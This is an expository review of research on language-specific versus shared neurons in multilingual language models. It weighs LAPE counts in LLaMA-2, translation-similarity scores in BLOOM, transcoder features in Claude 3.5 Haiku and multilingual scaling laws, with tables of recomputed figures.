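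When the researchers widened the hidden state from 768 to 960 dimensions, a model trained on 30 languages matched the 7-language model. For 100 languages, even 1,152 dimensions weren't enough to match it. They attribute this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 tokens, leaving fewer tokens for each language. They also enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, narrowing the layers to keep the total number of parameters the same, and accuracy rose by 2.8%. So at least part of the competition between languages is for space in the vocabulary, and extra neurons wouldn't reduce that part.

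Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the curse on a much larger scale. Their study covers 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss for each language with

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is model size and D is the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other letters are fitted constants. The second term captures the pressure on capacity and the third the need for data.

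They estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the capacity term by about 8% and lowers the data term by about 3%, because training on one language improves performance in others. To cover four times as many languages without losing performance in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 32% less text per language. Increasing model size reduced the penalty more than adding data did.

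This supports the first half of the capacity argument, that languages compete and that larger models reduce the competition. But the competition is mild. If each language needed its own neurons for everything, four times as many languages would need roughly four times as many neurons. An increase of 1.4 times suggests that languages share most of the capacity. Neither study looked at which neurons the larger models used. A larger model's loss would fall whether it reduced the penalty by separating languages or by building a better representation for all of them.

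The competition also varies between pairs of languages. Longpre and colleagues scored how much training on a second language helps or hurts the first in models with 2 billion parameters. A score of zero means no effect, and a negative score means interference. Pairs that share a writing system averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. If interference leads models to dedicate neurons to single languages, the effect should be weakest for pairs like French and Spanish, which were also the hardest to separate in LLaMA-2 70B.

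A theoretical result from August 2026 suggests that adding languages may take very little extra capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* proves that a representation space can keep its quality if its capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 then takes no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The proof concerns the structure of the representation space, so it doesn't establish how many feed-forward neurons a model needs. The paper also finds a curse of multilinguality in practice, whose strength depends on data, compute and evaluation conditions.

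### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues applied LAPE to LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and claimed directly that language-specific neurons in larger models tend to serve a single language.

Tang and colleagues base this claim on matrices of ablation results. Each row stands for the language whose neurons they zeroed, and each column for the language whose perplexity they then measured. The entry in the French row and Spanish column, for example, is the rise in Spanish perplexity after zeroing the French neurons. If every neuron served one language, all the large values would lie on the diagonal. They state the claim about model size in a single sentence and don't support it with a number, such as the ratio of perplexity increases on the diagonal to those elsewhere at each size.

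Their appendix lists how many neurons LAPE assigned to each language in every layer of all three models, so a check is possible. The table below adds up these counts. The percentages and the last four rows are calculated from the published figures and don't appear in the paper. Each percentage is the fraction of the selected neurons that LAPE assigned to that language.

| | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
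|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 (3%) | 161 (3%) | 836 (4%) |
| Chinese | 583 (17%) | 1,168 (21%) | 5,153 (22%) |
| French | 1,022 (29%) | 1,583 (29%) | 6,082 (27%) |
| Spanish | 838 (24%) | 1,255 (23%) | 6,154 (27%) |
| Vietnamese | 836 (24%) | 1,252 (23%) | 4,980 (22%) |
| Indonesian | 1,068 (30%) | 1,384 (25%) | 6,106 (27%) |
| Japanese | 582 (17%) | 1,435 (26%) | 5,216 (23%) |
| All assignments | 5,024 | 8,238 | 34,527 |
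| Selected neurons (1% of the model) | about 3,520 | about 5,530 | about 22,940 |
| Languages per selected neuron | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| Lowest possible share of single-language neurons | 57% | 51% | 49% |

The average number of languages per selected neuron rises slightly with model size, from 1.43 to 1.51. It should fall towards 1 if these neurons served fewer languages in larger models.

The average number of languages per selected neuron only sets a minimum for the share of these neurons with exactly one language, because the same average could come from many neurons with two languages or fewer with three or four. If s is this share, the other neurons have at least two languages each, so the average is at least s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s, and s is at least 2 minus the average. At 70B, this minimum is 49%. If the neurons with several languages had three each, the share would be about 75%.

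The counts are therefore compatible with a rise in single-language neurons, for example from 57% at 7B to 75% at 70B. But the remaining neurons would then each have to serve more languages in the larger model, three on average instead of two. That would be odd if extra capacity mainly lets languages use separate neurons.

The small rise in the average number of languages per neuron shouldn't be taken as evidence of more sharing either. It comes mostly from Chinese and Japanese, which together account for a much larger fraction of the selected neurons at 70B than at 7B, while the fractions for French, Vietnamese and Indonesian shrink. With a different set of languages, the average might have fallen. BLOOM 7.1B has 6,070 assignments for about 4,920 neurons, or 1.23 languages per neuron. This average differs from LLaMA-2 7B's by more than LLaMA-2 70B's does, although the BLOOM test left out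 Japanese and so couldn't include overlap between Japanese and Chinese. Because LAPE always selects 1% of neurons, none of these figures can show whether larger models have a larger share of language-specific neurons.

The counts for individual languages don't fit the capacity argument well. The patterns that improve predictions most should get their own neurons first, and in a corpus that is about 90% English, most of those patterns should be English. But English has by far the fewest language-specific neurons at all three sizes. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest for English in every model it examined, and very high proportions for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some of them. It suggests that these languages may need more dedicated neurons because they are complex or because the models saw little text in them. The counts are only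 weak evidence against the capacity argument, because LAPE leaves out any neuron that English shares with all the other languages.

### Activity and effect

A defender of Tang and colleagues can reply that the appendix tables record which languages a neuron is active in, while the ablation matrices record which languages suffer when it is zeroed. Suppose a neuron in LLaMA-2 70B is active on 60% of French tokens and 55% of Spanish ones. Both exceed the threshold of 0.515, so the tables count it for both languages. If only the French predictions depend on what it adds to the hidden state, zeroing it will damage French alone. Neurons could therefore become more specialised in their effects as models grow, even if their activity overlaps as much as before.

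The reply is reasonable, and the tables can't rule it out. But the matrices could also look cleaner because a larger model copes better with the loss of any neuron. All the damage would then shrink, and the smaller values away from the diagonal might become too small to notice even if their ratio to the diagonal stayed the same. The French neurons in Pythia show that a single neuron can matter much less in a larger model. GPT-4's ratings of LLaMA-2's answers also still showed considerable damage to other languages at 70B, and Tang and colleagues give no such ratings for the two smaller sizes.

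*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison on newer models. It tested three chat models on English, Spanish and Chinese text and on program code. For each neuron, the average absolute activation in each of these four domains was divided by the sum of the four averages, so a neuron with no preference scores 0.25 in every domain. A neuron counted as selective if it scored above 0.60 in one domain. A neuron that is equally active in two domains can't score above 0.50 in either, so this threshold picks out neurons with one clearly dominant domain. The number of selective neurons can vary from model to model.

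They then zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for each domain. The damage in the table is the rise in negative log-likelihood beyond what zeroing the same number of random neurons caused. A negative value means that zeroing random neurons caused a larger rise.

| Model | Neurons | Selective neurons | Damage to own domain | Damage to other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 250,880 | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
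| Llama-3.2-3B | 229,376 | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 |

Disabling selective neurons does steadily more damage as model size increases, although the share of these neurons doesn't rise steadily. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on their selective neurons without having proportionally more of them. The defence of Tang and colleagues depends on this kind of difference between neurons' activity and their effect.

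The three models come from different developers, though, and Llama-3.2-3B has 9% fewer neurons than Qwen2.5-1.5B despite having about twice as many parameters, so it has no extra neurons to dedicate to single languages. The high average for Mistral-7B also depends heavily on Chinese, where the damage was 8.58. Its other three domains average about 1.63, less than the four-domain average in either smaller model. When the researchers zeroed only 0.5% of neurons, the damage to Chinese was 6.09 in Mistral-7B and 0.57 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen's developer trained it on a lot of Chinese, so its Chinese processing may be spread over more neurons, and the difference could have little to do with size.

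Damage to the other domains was close to zero in all three models, even the smallest, so a larger model had little damage to reduce. This is evidence against the idea that small models have to use the same neurons for different languages. However, the test included no closely related languages, which are the most likely to share neurons.

Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to languages that included close relatives, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model family from Cohere. Related languages shared many of their selected neurons in all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Dutch shared 250 neurons, about three quarters of its total, with Afrikaans. Close relatives therefore still share many neurons at 32 billion parameters, at least when LAPE assigns neurons by their activity.

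## The view that larger models rely more on a shared representation

Dutch and Afrikaans may share neurons simply because they spell and inflect words alike. A second view is that even languages as different as English and Chinese share neurons. On this view, a model's first layers convert text in any language into a representation of its meaning. The middle layers process that representation in much the same way whatever the language, and the last layers turn the result into words of the output language.

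The account also suggests that a larger model would use most of its extra neurons for the shared representation. Converting a language to and from that representation takes knowledge of its words and grammar, which are the same regardless of the model's size. Facts about the world are much harder to exhaust. There is decent evidence that a sentence and its translation produce more similar activity in larger models, but very little evidence that the share of language-specific neurons falls.

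### Two scores from translated Bible verses

The most direct evidence about size comes from Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*. They ran 100 randomly chosen Bible verses through models of different sizes in nine languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese). For each verse in each language, they averaged every neuron's activation over the tokens, joined the averages from all layers into one vector and scaled it to unit length. In BLOOM 7.1B, this vector has about 492,000 entries. For LLaMA-2, they recorded the product of each gated neuron's two halves, whereas LAPE uses only the gate.

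They then computed the cosine between every pair of lists and took three averages:

- A, for different verses in the same language
- B, for the same verse in different languages
- C, for different verses in different languages.

The Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS) measures how far activity depends on the language, and the Semantic Alignment Development Score (SADS) measures how far it depends on the meaning:

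LRDS = A − C, and SADS = B − C.

Suppose pairs of French verses have an average cosine similarity of 0.80, verses and their translations 0.70, and unrelated verses in different languages 0.60. Then LRDS is 0.20 and SADS is 0.10, so language affects this model's activity more than meaning does.

In BLOOM 7.1B, verses in the same language produced clearly similar activity, and so did translations of the same verse, even in Chinese and Arabic, which share no tokens with the other languages. Activity was more similar among French, Spanish and Portuguese than among other languages.

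Zeng and colleagues compared five BLOOM models, with 560 million, 1.1 billion, 1.7 billion, 3 billion and 7.1 billion parameters. As size increased, LRDS fell and SADS rose. LLaMA-2 showed the same trends at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, although the similarity between translations was weaker than in BLOOM. Zeng and colleagues attribute this difference to LLaMA-2's mostly English training data. They plot the scores and describe the direction of the trends but don't discuss how large the changes are.

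As models get larger, LRDS falls and SADS rises. Both scores subtract C, so this requires B to rise relative to A. In other words, a verse becomes more like its translation, compared with how much it resembles other verses in its own language. A general increase in similarity across all text would not explain this pattern, because it would raise C and could pull both scores down together. The pattern appears in two model families with very different training data, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one corpus.

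Using Bible verses may have exaggerated the effect. The Bible is among the most widely translated and copied books, so the models' training data probably included many of these verses in several languages. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, BLOOM 7.1B continues the first verse of Genesis with the verses that follow it, almost word for word. Similarity between translations might be lower for sentences that weren't in the training data.

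Zeng and colleagues also gave the BLOOM models a reasoning test. The models read a four-sentence story in one language and chose between two endings in English, so they had to connect text across languages. Larger models did better, but they are also better at choosing endings in general, so a gain on Spanish stories is evidence of better alignment only if it exceeds the gain on English ones. Zeng and colleagues don't make that comparison.

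### Why the scores don't settle the share

LRDS and SADS describe the activity of all neurons together, so both can move in the reported direction even if the share of language-specific neurons goes up.

In the earlier example, French and Vietnamese neurons made up half of the small model and two thirds of the larger one. Suppose one of the two shared neurons responds to light and the other to water. In the small model, a French verse about light produces the activations (2, 0, 1, 0). The cosine is 0.20 between a French verse about light and one about water, 0.80 between a verse and its translation, and zero between different verses in different languages. So LRDS is 0.20 and SADS is 0.80.

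In the larger model, the same verse produces (4, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). LRDS falls to 0.11 and SADS rises to 0.89, although the share of language-specific neurons has gone up.

Counting language-specific neurons at each model size would settle whether their share falls as models grow. Zeng and colleagues developed a way to count them and use it to follow one model through training, but when comparing sizes they report only LRDS, SADS and accuracy on the story test. Their evidence supports the claim that larger models represent translations more similarly, but not that a smaller share of those models' neurons is language-specific.

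### Removing a language's key region

Their counting method starts from the similarity between verses in the same language. Each neuron contributes part of this similarity. For neuron k and language l, the contribution is

S(k, l) = Σ a(k, i) × a(k, j), summed over all pairs of verses i and j in language l,

where a(k, i) is the neuron's scaled average activation on verse i. A neuron that is strongly active on every verse contributes a lot, but it may do so in every language. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each contribution with the same neuron's mean over the nine languages:

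z(k, l) = (S(k, l) − mean of S(k) over languages) / standard deviation of S(k) over languages.

If z is above 2, the neuron belongs to the key region of language l. This threshold doesn't fix the number of neurons in a region.

With nine languages, no neuron can exceed the z threshold of 2 for more than one language, so every neuron in a key region is a single-language neuron by construction. Zeng and colleagues don't mention this. A neuron that contributes in only one language has a z of √8, or about 2.83, for that language. If it contributes equally in two languages and not at all in the other seven, its z is √(7/2), or about 1.87, for both, and the method leaves it out.

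Zeng and colleagues tested the regions by switching them off one at a time and measuring perplexity on BBC news articles. The table shows the results for BLOOM 7.1B. The last column gives the smallest and largest rise in perplexity among the eight other languages.

| Region removed | Share of all neurons | Rise in own perplexity | Rise in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 22% | 3–5% |
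| Chinese | 6.3% | 47% | 4–7% |
| French | 2.9% | 20% | 1–2% |
| Spanish | 1.5% | 17% | 1–6% |
| Portuguese | 1.8% | 27% | 1–3% |
| Arabic | 9.4% | 309% | 47–109% |
| Vietnamese | 9.3% | 83% | 14–18% |
| Hindi | 4.5% | 220% | 6–12% |
| Indonesian | 3.1% | 1,498% | 3–6% |

Most of the table fits the idea of separate regions very well. Removing the Indonesian region, about 3% of the neurons, raised perplexity on Indonesian text from about 21 to 330 and hardly affected the other languages. For comparison, removing a random 10% of all neurons raised perplexity by 10% to 13%, depending on the language. Removing the Vietnamese region raised perplexity on other languages by only a little more than that, so this effect may mostly reflect the region's size.

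The Arabic region is an exception. It is about as large as the Vietnamese one, but removing it raised perplexity by 47% in Chinese, 55% in English, 80% in Indonesian and 109% in Hindi. In English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, perplexity rose more when the Arabic region was removed than when the language's own region was. Zeng and colleagues write that the perplexity of other languages remained almost the same, which is wrong for the Arabic region.

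The z-score may explain the problem. It compares a neuron only with itself, so a neuron that contributes 1.00 in eight languages and 1.01 in Arabic also gets a z of 2.83. All nine languages may need such a neuron. If the Arabic region contains many neurons like this, its size is a poor measure of how much of the model is devoted to Arabic. The same doubt applies to the other regions, although their ablation results are much cleaner.

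Zeng and colleagues suggest that Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese have large regions because they differ most from the other languages and are harder to align with them. The threshold is a simpler explanation for part of this pattern, because it excludes neurons that are equally important for two languages, and Spanish, Portuguese and French probably share many neurons. Their small regions may therefore mean only that the test includes closely related languages, and a neuron that French and Spanish share is still far from language-neutral.

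In LLaMA-2 7B, the regions range from 3.1% of neurons for Portuguese to 16.5% for Vietnamese. Removing the Vietnamese region multiplied Vietnamese perplexity by about 19 and raised that of the other languages by 37% to 82%. Much of the rise in the other languages would be expected from removing that many neurons, since removing a random 17% raised perplexity by 31% to 62%. English was the language least affected by the removal of its own region, with a 10% rise in perplexity. Removing the Hindi, Indonesian or Vietnamese region raised English perplexity more.

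A few sample outputs support the idea that a model can keep the content of a text while losing the language. Without its French region, BLOOM 7.1B continued French verses from Genesis in Spanish or a mixture of French and Spanish, but still wrote about God creating the earth and light. Without its Chinese region, the model produced malformed characters or nothing at all for some Chinese prompts, apparently because it had no closely related language to use instead. There were only three prompts per language, so these outputs illustrate the idea but are a weak test of it.

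### Changes during training

BigScience released versions of BLOOM 7.1B from different points in its training, so Zeng and colleagues could repeat their measurements with model size held constant. As training went on, the key regions shrank, LRDS fell and SADS rose. The model also got better at choosing English endings for stories in other languages.

The total number of neurons was constant, so a shrinking region means a falling share. A falling share is what the view predicts, but this result concerns training rather than model size. Zeng and colleagues think a model needs fewer neurons to convert a language as it becomes more familiar with that language. A larger model might become more familiar with a language from the same text, in which case size would have a similar effect. With more training, the smaller BLOOM models might also have caught up with the larger ones.

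The remaining key neurons were mostly in the first and last few layers, and they became denser in the first layers as training progressed. Zeng and colleagues say the same happens as model size increases, but they show the distribution over layers only for different training steps.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku, a relatively light commercial model the company released in October 2024, with a smaller model. They trained a transcoder rather than counting neurons. A transcoder approximates the output of the feed-forward layers with a much larger set of learned features. Each feature is rarely active, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "opposite" or "text in French". The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

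Lindsey and colleagues first asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages and in turn activated features for largeness. Other features indicated the language, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text, and helped select the right word for "large". Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only ten were among the most influential features in every language, so the three computations overlapped but weren't identical.

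To check that the model used these features, Lindsey and colleagues changed them. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. They had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, although the switch began at about four times in all three languages. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. When they replaced the early features that identify the language, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

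One set of prompts can't show how common such sharing is, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore ran a broader test on paragraphs about many topics, with translations into French and Chinese written by Claude. For each paragraph, they recorded which features became active anywhere in the text. They then computed, separately for each layer and each pair of languages,

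overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one version.

If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 1,000 features in a layer, and 400 of these are the same, the overlap is 400 / 1,600, or 25%. Some features are active in almost any text, so two paragraphs can overlap without sharing any meaning. As a baseline, Lindsey and colleagues calculated the same overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

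Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were more shared across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more feature overlap between translations than the smaller model. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet, which counts against the idea that the larger model only got better at recognising similar words. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model.

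This is some of the best evidence for the view, because it comes from a newer model than LLaMA-2 and includes languages with different scripts. But it compares only two models, and Anthropic doesn't identify the smaller one. The smaller model may have had less Chinese in its training data, or less training overall. Each model also needs its own transcoder, so differences between the transcoders could affect the overlap.

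The phrase "proportion of its features" can also mislead. The test measures the overlap between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation, not the fraction of all the model's features or neurons that are shared. A model could have many features for French grammar that are active one at a time, and they would make up only a small part of the activity on any given paragraph.

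English also has a special role in Haiku. The shared features for "large" are often connected more directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Those equivalents depend more on language-specific output features. Lindsey and colleagues describe the middle layers as genuinely multilingual, with English as the default output.

Tang and colleagues found a similar preference in LLaMA-2 70B. They shifted each sentence's representation by the difference between the average representations of its language and a target language, then compared the result with the representation of the sentence's actual translation. The similarity was clearly highest when the target was English. In the largest BLOOM model, which was trained on a more balanced corpus, several languages, including English and Chinese, had this central role. A dominant language may not be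 necessary for sharing. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models with different proportions of English and found shared representations even without one.

### Where language-specific neurons are located

If outer layers convert languages and middle layers work on shared content, language-specific neurons should be rare in the middle, as they are in LLaMA-2 70B. LAPE makes roughly 100 language assignments in each of layers 5 to 47, covering at most 0.35% of a layer's neurons, compared with about 7,000 assignments in layer 2. Layers 5 to 47 make up more than half of the model but have only 12% of all assignments. The similarity between translations is higher in layers where language-specific neurons are rarer.

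Tang and colleagues' explanation of the two clusters fits this account. They say the first layers need many language-specific neurons to map each language into the common space, and the last layers need them to select tokens from the output language's vocabulary.

The counts in Tang and colleagues' appendix can be used to check whether the pattern becomes stronger with size, if each model's layers are divided into four equal groups. Each percentage below is the share of all language assignments that falls in that group.

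| Layers | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| Second quarter | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| Last quarter | 40% | 33% | 44% |

The division between outer and middle layers already exists at 7 billion parameters, and it doesn't become steadily sharper as the model grows. The two middle quarters together have 32% of the assignments at 7B, 37% at 13B and 29% at 70B. The neurons also don't move towards the first layers with size, contrary to what Zeng and colleagues say. Because LAPE selects a fixed quota of neurons, it isn't clear from these figures whether the middle layers of a larger model have a smaller share of language-specific neurons overall.

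Language-specific neurons are rarest in the second quarter of the layers. The third quarter has about three to four times as many assignments of neurons to languages as the second in LLaMA-2 7B and 70B, and more than twice as many in the 13B model. "Middle layers" is therefore a loose description of where these neurons are rare. Processing specific to the output language begins well before the last few layers.

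Other models may lack the cluster in the first layers. In BLOOM 7.1B, 99% of LAPE's assignments are in the last ten of 30 layers, but Zeng and colleagues found key neurons in both the first and the last layers of the same model. One likely reason is that LAPE requires a neuron to be active on a large fraction of tokens in some language, whereas the z-score does not. BLOOM's first layers could have language-specific neurons that are active too rarely to meet LAPE's requirement.

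In Zeng and colleagues' layer scores for BLOOM 7.1B, LRDS is high in the first and last layers and low in between, while SADS shows the opposite pattern. LLaMA-2 7B is an exception, because its LRDS is high in the last layers but relatively low in the first. Zeng and colleagues think this may be due to the mostly English training data. However, LAPE puts more than a quarter of its assignments for the same model in the first two layers. Across models and methods, the evidence for language-specific processing is more consistent near the output than near the input.

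### Language identity in every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenged the division between language-specific and language-neutral layers, arguing that language-specific features are represented everywhere. They tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers, and examined the hidden state rather than individual neurons. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the hidden state over all tokens.

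Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French, computed the average position of each language, and checked which average each sentence was closest to. In layers 1, 8 and 16, 98% to 99% of the sentences were closest to the average of their own language. If a layer represented only meaning, the three versions of a sentence would be about equally close to each average. The three groups overlapped somewhat more in layer 8 than in layer 16 but remained clearly separate.

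In another experiment, they trained a classifier for each layer to identify about 200 languages from the averaged hidden states, with 5,000 sentences per language. The average F1 over all languages was 0.91 in the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.91 in every other layer. If the middle layers discarded information about the language, the score should have dipped there and recovered towards the output, but it did not recover and stayed at 0.88 in the last layer.

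They also tested 70 sentences that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). When they put an unambiguous sentence before one of these, the hidden state of the ambiguous sentence moved towards the language of the added sentence. Portuguese context moved it further than Spanish context, because from layer 4 onwards the model tended to place ambiguous sentences closer to Spanish. The shifts were larger in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, so the middle layers seem to carry information about language from the context and not just from the sentence's spelling.

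These results rule out a strong version of the account, in which the middle layers hold only meaning, but they are compatible with a weaker one. Because the hidden state is a running sum, information that an early layer writes there can remain available to all later layers. A classifier could therefore identify the language from the hidden state at layer 8 even if layer 8 had no language-specific neurons. Even the layers of LLaMA-2 70B with the fewest language-specific neurons have some, and a classifier doesn't need many to identify the language.

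Another limitation of the distance test is that it cannot rule out a shared representation. Suppose each sentence's hidden state is the sum of two parts, one for its meaning and one that is the same for all sentences in that language. If the language part is large enough, nearly every Spanish sentence will be closest to the Spanish average, as Martins and Dunn found. But the part for meaning could still be identical in all three languages, and later layers could process it in the same way.

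The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this picture, since Lindsey and colleagues could change the language of an answer without changing its meaning, and change its meaning without changing its language. Zeng and colleagues' results for BLOOM 7.1B also fit, since verses in the same language produced similar activity, but translations of the same verse still stood out as similar. Martins and Dunn themselves say that their results don't exclude language-neutral information about concepts in the middle layers. They suggest describing each layer by how strongly it expresses the language instead of dividing layers into two kinds.

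Their study covers a single model with 1 billion parameters, so it can't show what happens as models grow. If larger models do rely more on a shared representation, language should dominate most in a model this small. A language classifier might still score just as well on a model with 70 billion parameters, because it needs only a small signal to identify the language. A better test would measure how much of the variation in the hidden state comes from language and how much from meaning, at several sizes within one model family.

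## The view that size by itself changes little

The remaining view is that larger models have much the same proportions of language-specific and shared neurons as smaller ones. This is harder to establish than a trend, because coarse measurements can miss a real difference.

### How translation models divide their capacity

The most precise version of the view comes from machine translation. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. A typical model learned two language pairs, such as English to German and English to Chinese. The researchers varied each pair's weight p, the probability that a training example came from that pair. They had at least 600 million sentences per pair and trained each model until it had almost stopped improving, so model size was the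 main limit on performance.

For each pair, the loss on new text followed

loss = β × N^(−α) + L∞,

where N is model size and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size. When the weight of a pair changed, β changed a lot, but α and L∞ hardly moved. All the estimates of each were within two standard deviations of one another.

Fernandes and colleagues then defined a pair's effective number of parameters as the size that a model trained on that pair alone would need to reach the same loss. If β(1) is the value for a model trained only on that pair, setting the two losses equal gives

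β(p) × N^(−α) = β(1) × N_eff^(−α), so N_eff / N = (β(1) / β(p))^(1/α).

The formula for a language pair's effective share of the model doesn't include model size. Suppose α is 0.25 and a lower weight makes β 20% higher than it is for a model trained on that pair alone. The pair's effective share is then (1/1.2)⁴, or 48%, whether the model has 20 million parameters or 1 billion.

When the models translated out of English, a language pair with weight p in a model of size N did about as well as it would have in a model of size pN trained on that pair alone. German and French interfered with each other about as much as German and Chinese did, so the choice of languages made no clear difference. When the models translated into English, the pairs helped each other, and each did better than its weight would suggest.

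The relationship held across a fiftyfold range of sizes, which is fairly strong evidence that size has no effect. But effective parameters measure performance, not what individual neurons do. Two language pairs could each have an effective share of 50% in a model where every neuron is used for both, or in one where each pair has its own half of the neurons. Fernandes and colleagues also tested only two pairs at a time, all with plenty of data.

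In the loss formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted to language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a language's effective share also can't depend on model size, because the number of languages and model size are separate factors in the capacity term. This follows from the form of the equation, so it adds little independent support.

### Classing neurons one example at a time

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, looked at the neurons directly. They gave a model the same input in up to ten languages and recorded which feed-forward neurons had an activation above zero on the last token, where the model predicts its answer. They then put each neuron in one of four classes:

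- active in every language
- active in some languages
- active in exactly one language
- inactive in all of them.

They repeated this for every example in a test set and averaged the percentages. The method doesn't fix the size of the classes in advance, so in principle it can detect a change in their shares.

To test the effect of size, Wang and colleagues ran BLOOMZ models with 0.56, 1, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters on XNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions. They saw no identifiable pattern with size in a chart of the percentages in each layer, but they gave no statistic and cautioned that the range of sizes was limited and the result might be unreliable. They also noticed more inactive neurons in the upper layers of the largest model, so the three active classes together must have had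 a smaller share there.

The differences between model families were easier to see. The table gives the percentages of all neurons for the same task.

| Class | BLOOMZ 7.1B | LLaMA-2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|
| Active in every language | 9.85% | 22.42% |
| Active in some languages | 10.30% | 17.48% |
| Active in exactly one language | 3.12% | 4.75% |
| Inactive in all languages | 76.73% | 55.35% |

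LLaMA-2 has more than twice BLOOMZ's share of neurons active in every language, though the two models are nearly the same size. Most of this gap is because LLaMA-2's neurons are active more often. Among neurons active in at least one language, 42% in BLOOMZ and 50% in LLaMA-2 are active in every language, and 13% and 11%, respectively, are active in exactly one.

The class of neurons active in exactly one language differs from LAPE's single-language neurons because it can include neurons that respond to no particular language. If a neuron is active on a random 10% of tokens, whatever the language, the probability that it is active on exactly one of nine translations of an example is 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or about 39%. Wang and colleagues found that almost no neuron stayed in the same class across all examples, as one would expect if chance plays a large part. Many neurons in the one-language class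 may have no stable connection to any language, and they could hide a trend among those that do.

The ablation results also support this view. Zeroing the neurons active in every language cut BLOOMZ's accuracy on German XNLI from 41.8% to 3.5%, while zeroing those active in only one language left it at 41.7%. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%, so the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a neuron active in only one language can't do much for the other eight.

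XNLI may be a poor task for finding language-specific neurons. The model has to choose between "true", "false" and "inconclusive", and the answer depends on the meaning of the sentences. When Wang and colleagues asked BLOOMZ to name capital cities, they found more neurons active in one or some languages and far fewer active in all. They didn't repeat the size comparison on that task.

### A fixed number of neurons in eight models

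Kojima and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their activity picks out a language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. To score a neuron for French, they sorted all 3,000 texts by this average and computed the average precision, which is high if the French texts come first. For example, if two of six texts are French and they rank first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first French text and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83.

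The researchers kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. A low score for French means that the neuron is less active in French than in the other languages. The low-scoring neurons also affect which language the model writes in. When the researchers set only the top 1,000 Chinese neurons of BLOOM 1.7B to their typical values for Chinese, 1% of the model's texts were in Chinese, compared with 89% when they set only the bottom 1,000.

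The researchers selected 2,000 neurons per language by default in all eight models, which included three sizes of XGLM, a multilingual model family from Meta. The table's last column gives the percentage of generated texts that were in the target language after the researchers set that language's 2,000 neurons to their typical values, averaged over the six languages. Without the intervention, the averages were between 8.5% and 14.5%. The selected shares and the overlaps expected by chance are calculated from the published totals.

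| Model | Units counted | Share selected per language | Neurons shared by Spanish and French | Expected by chance | Texts in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 221,184 | 0.90% | 57 | 18 | 88% |
| XGLM 1.7B | 442,368 | 0.45% | 60 | 9 | 69% |
| XGLM 2.9B | 884,736 | 0.23% | 28 | 5 | 72% |
| BLOOM 560M | 221,184 | 0.90% | 168 | 18 | 85% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 442,368 | 0.45% | 140 | 9 | 93% |
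| BLOOM 3B | 691,200 | 0.29% | 98 | 6 | 86% |
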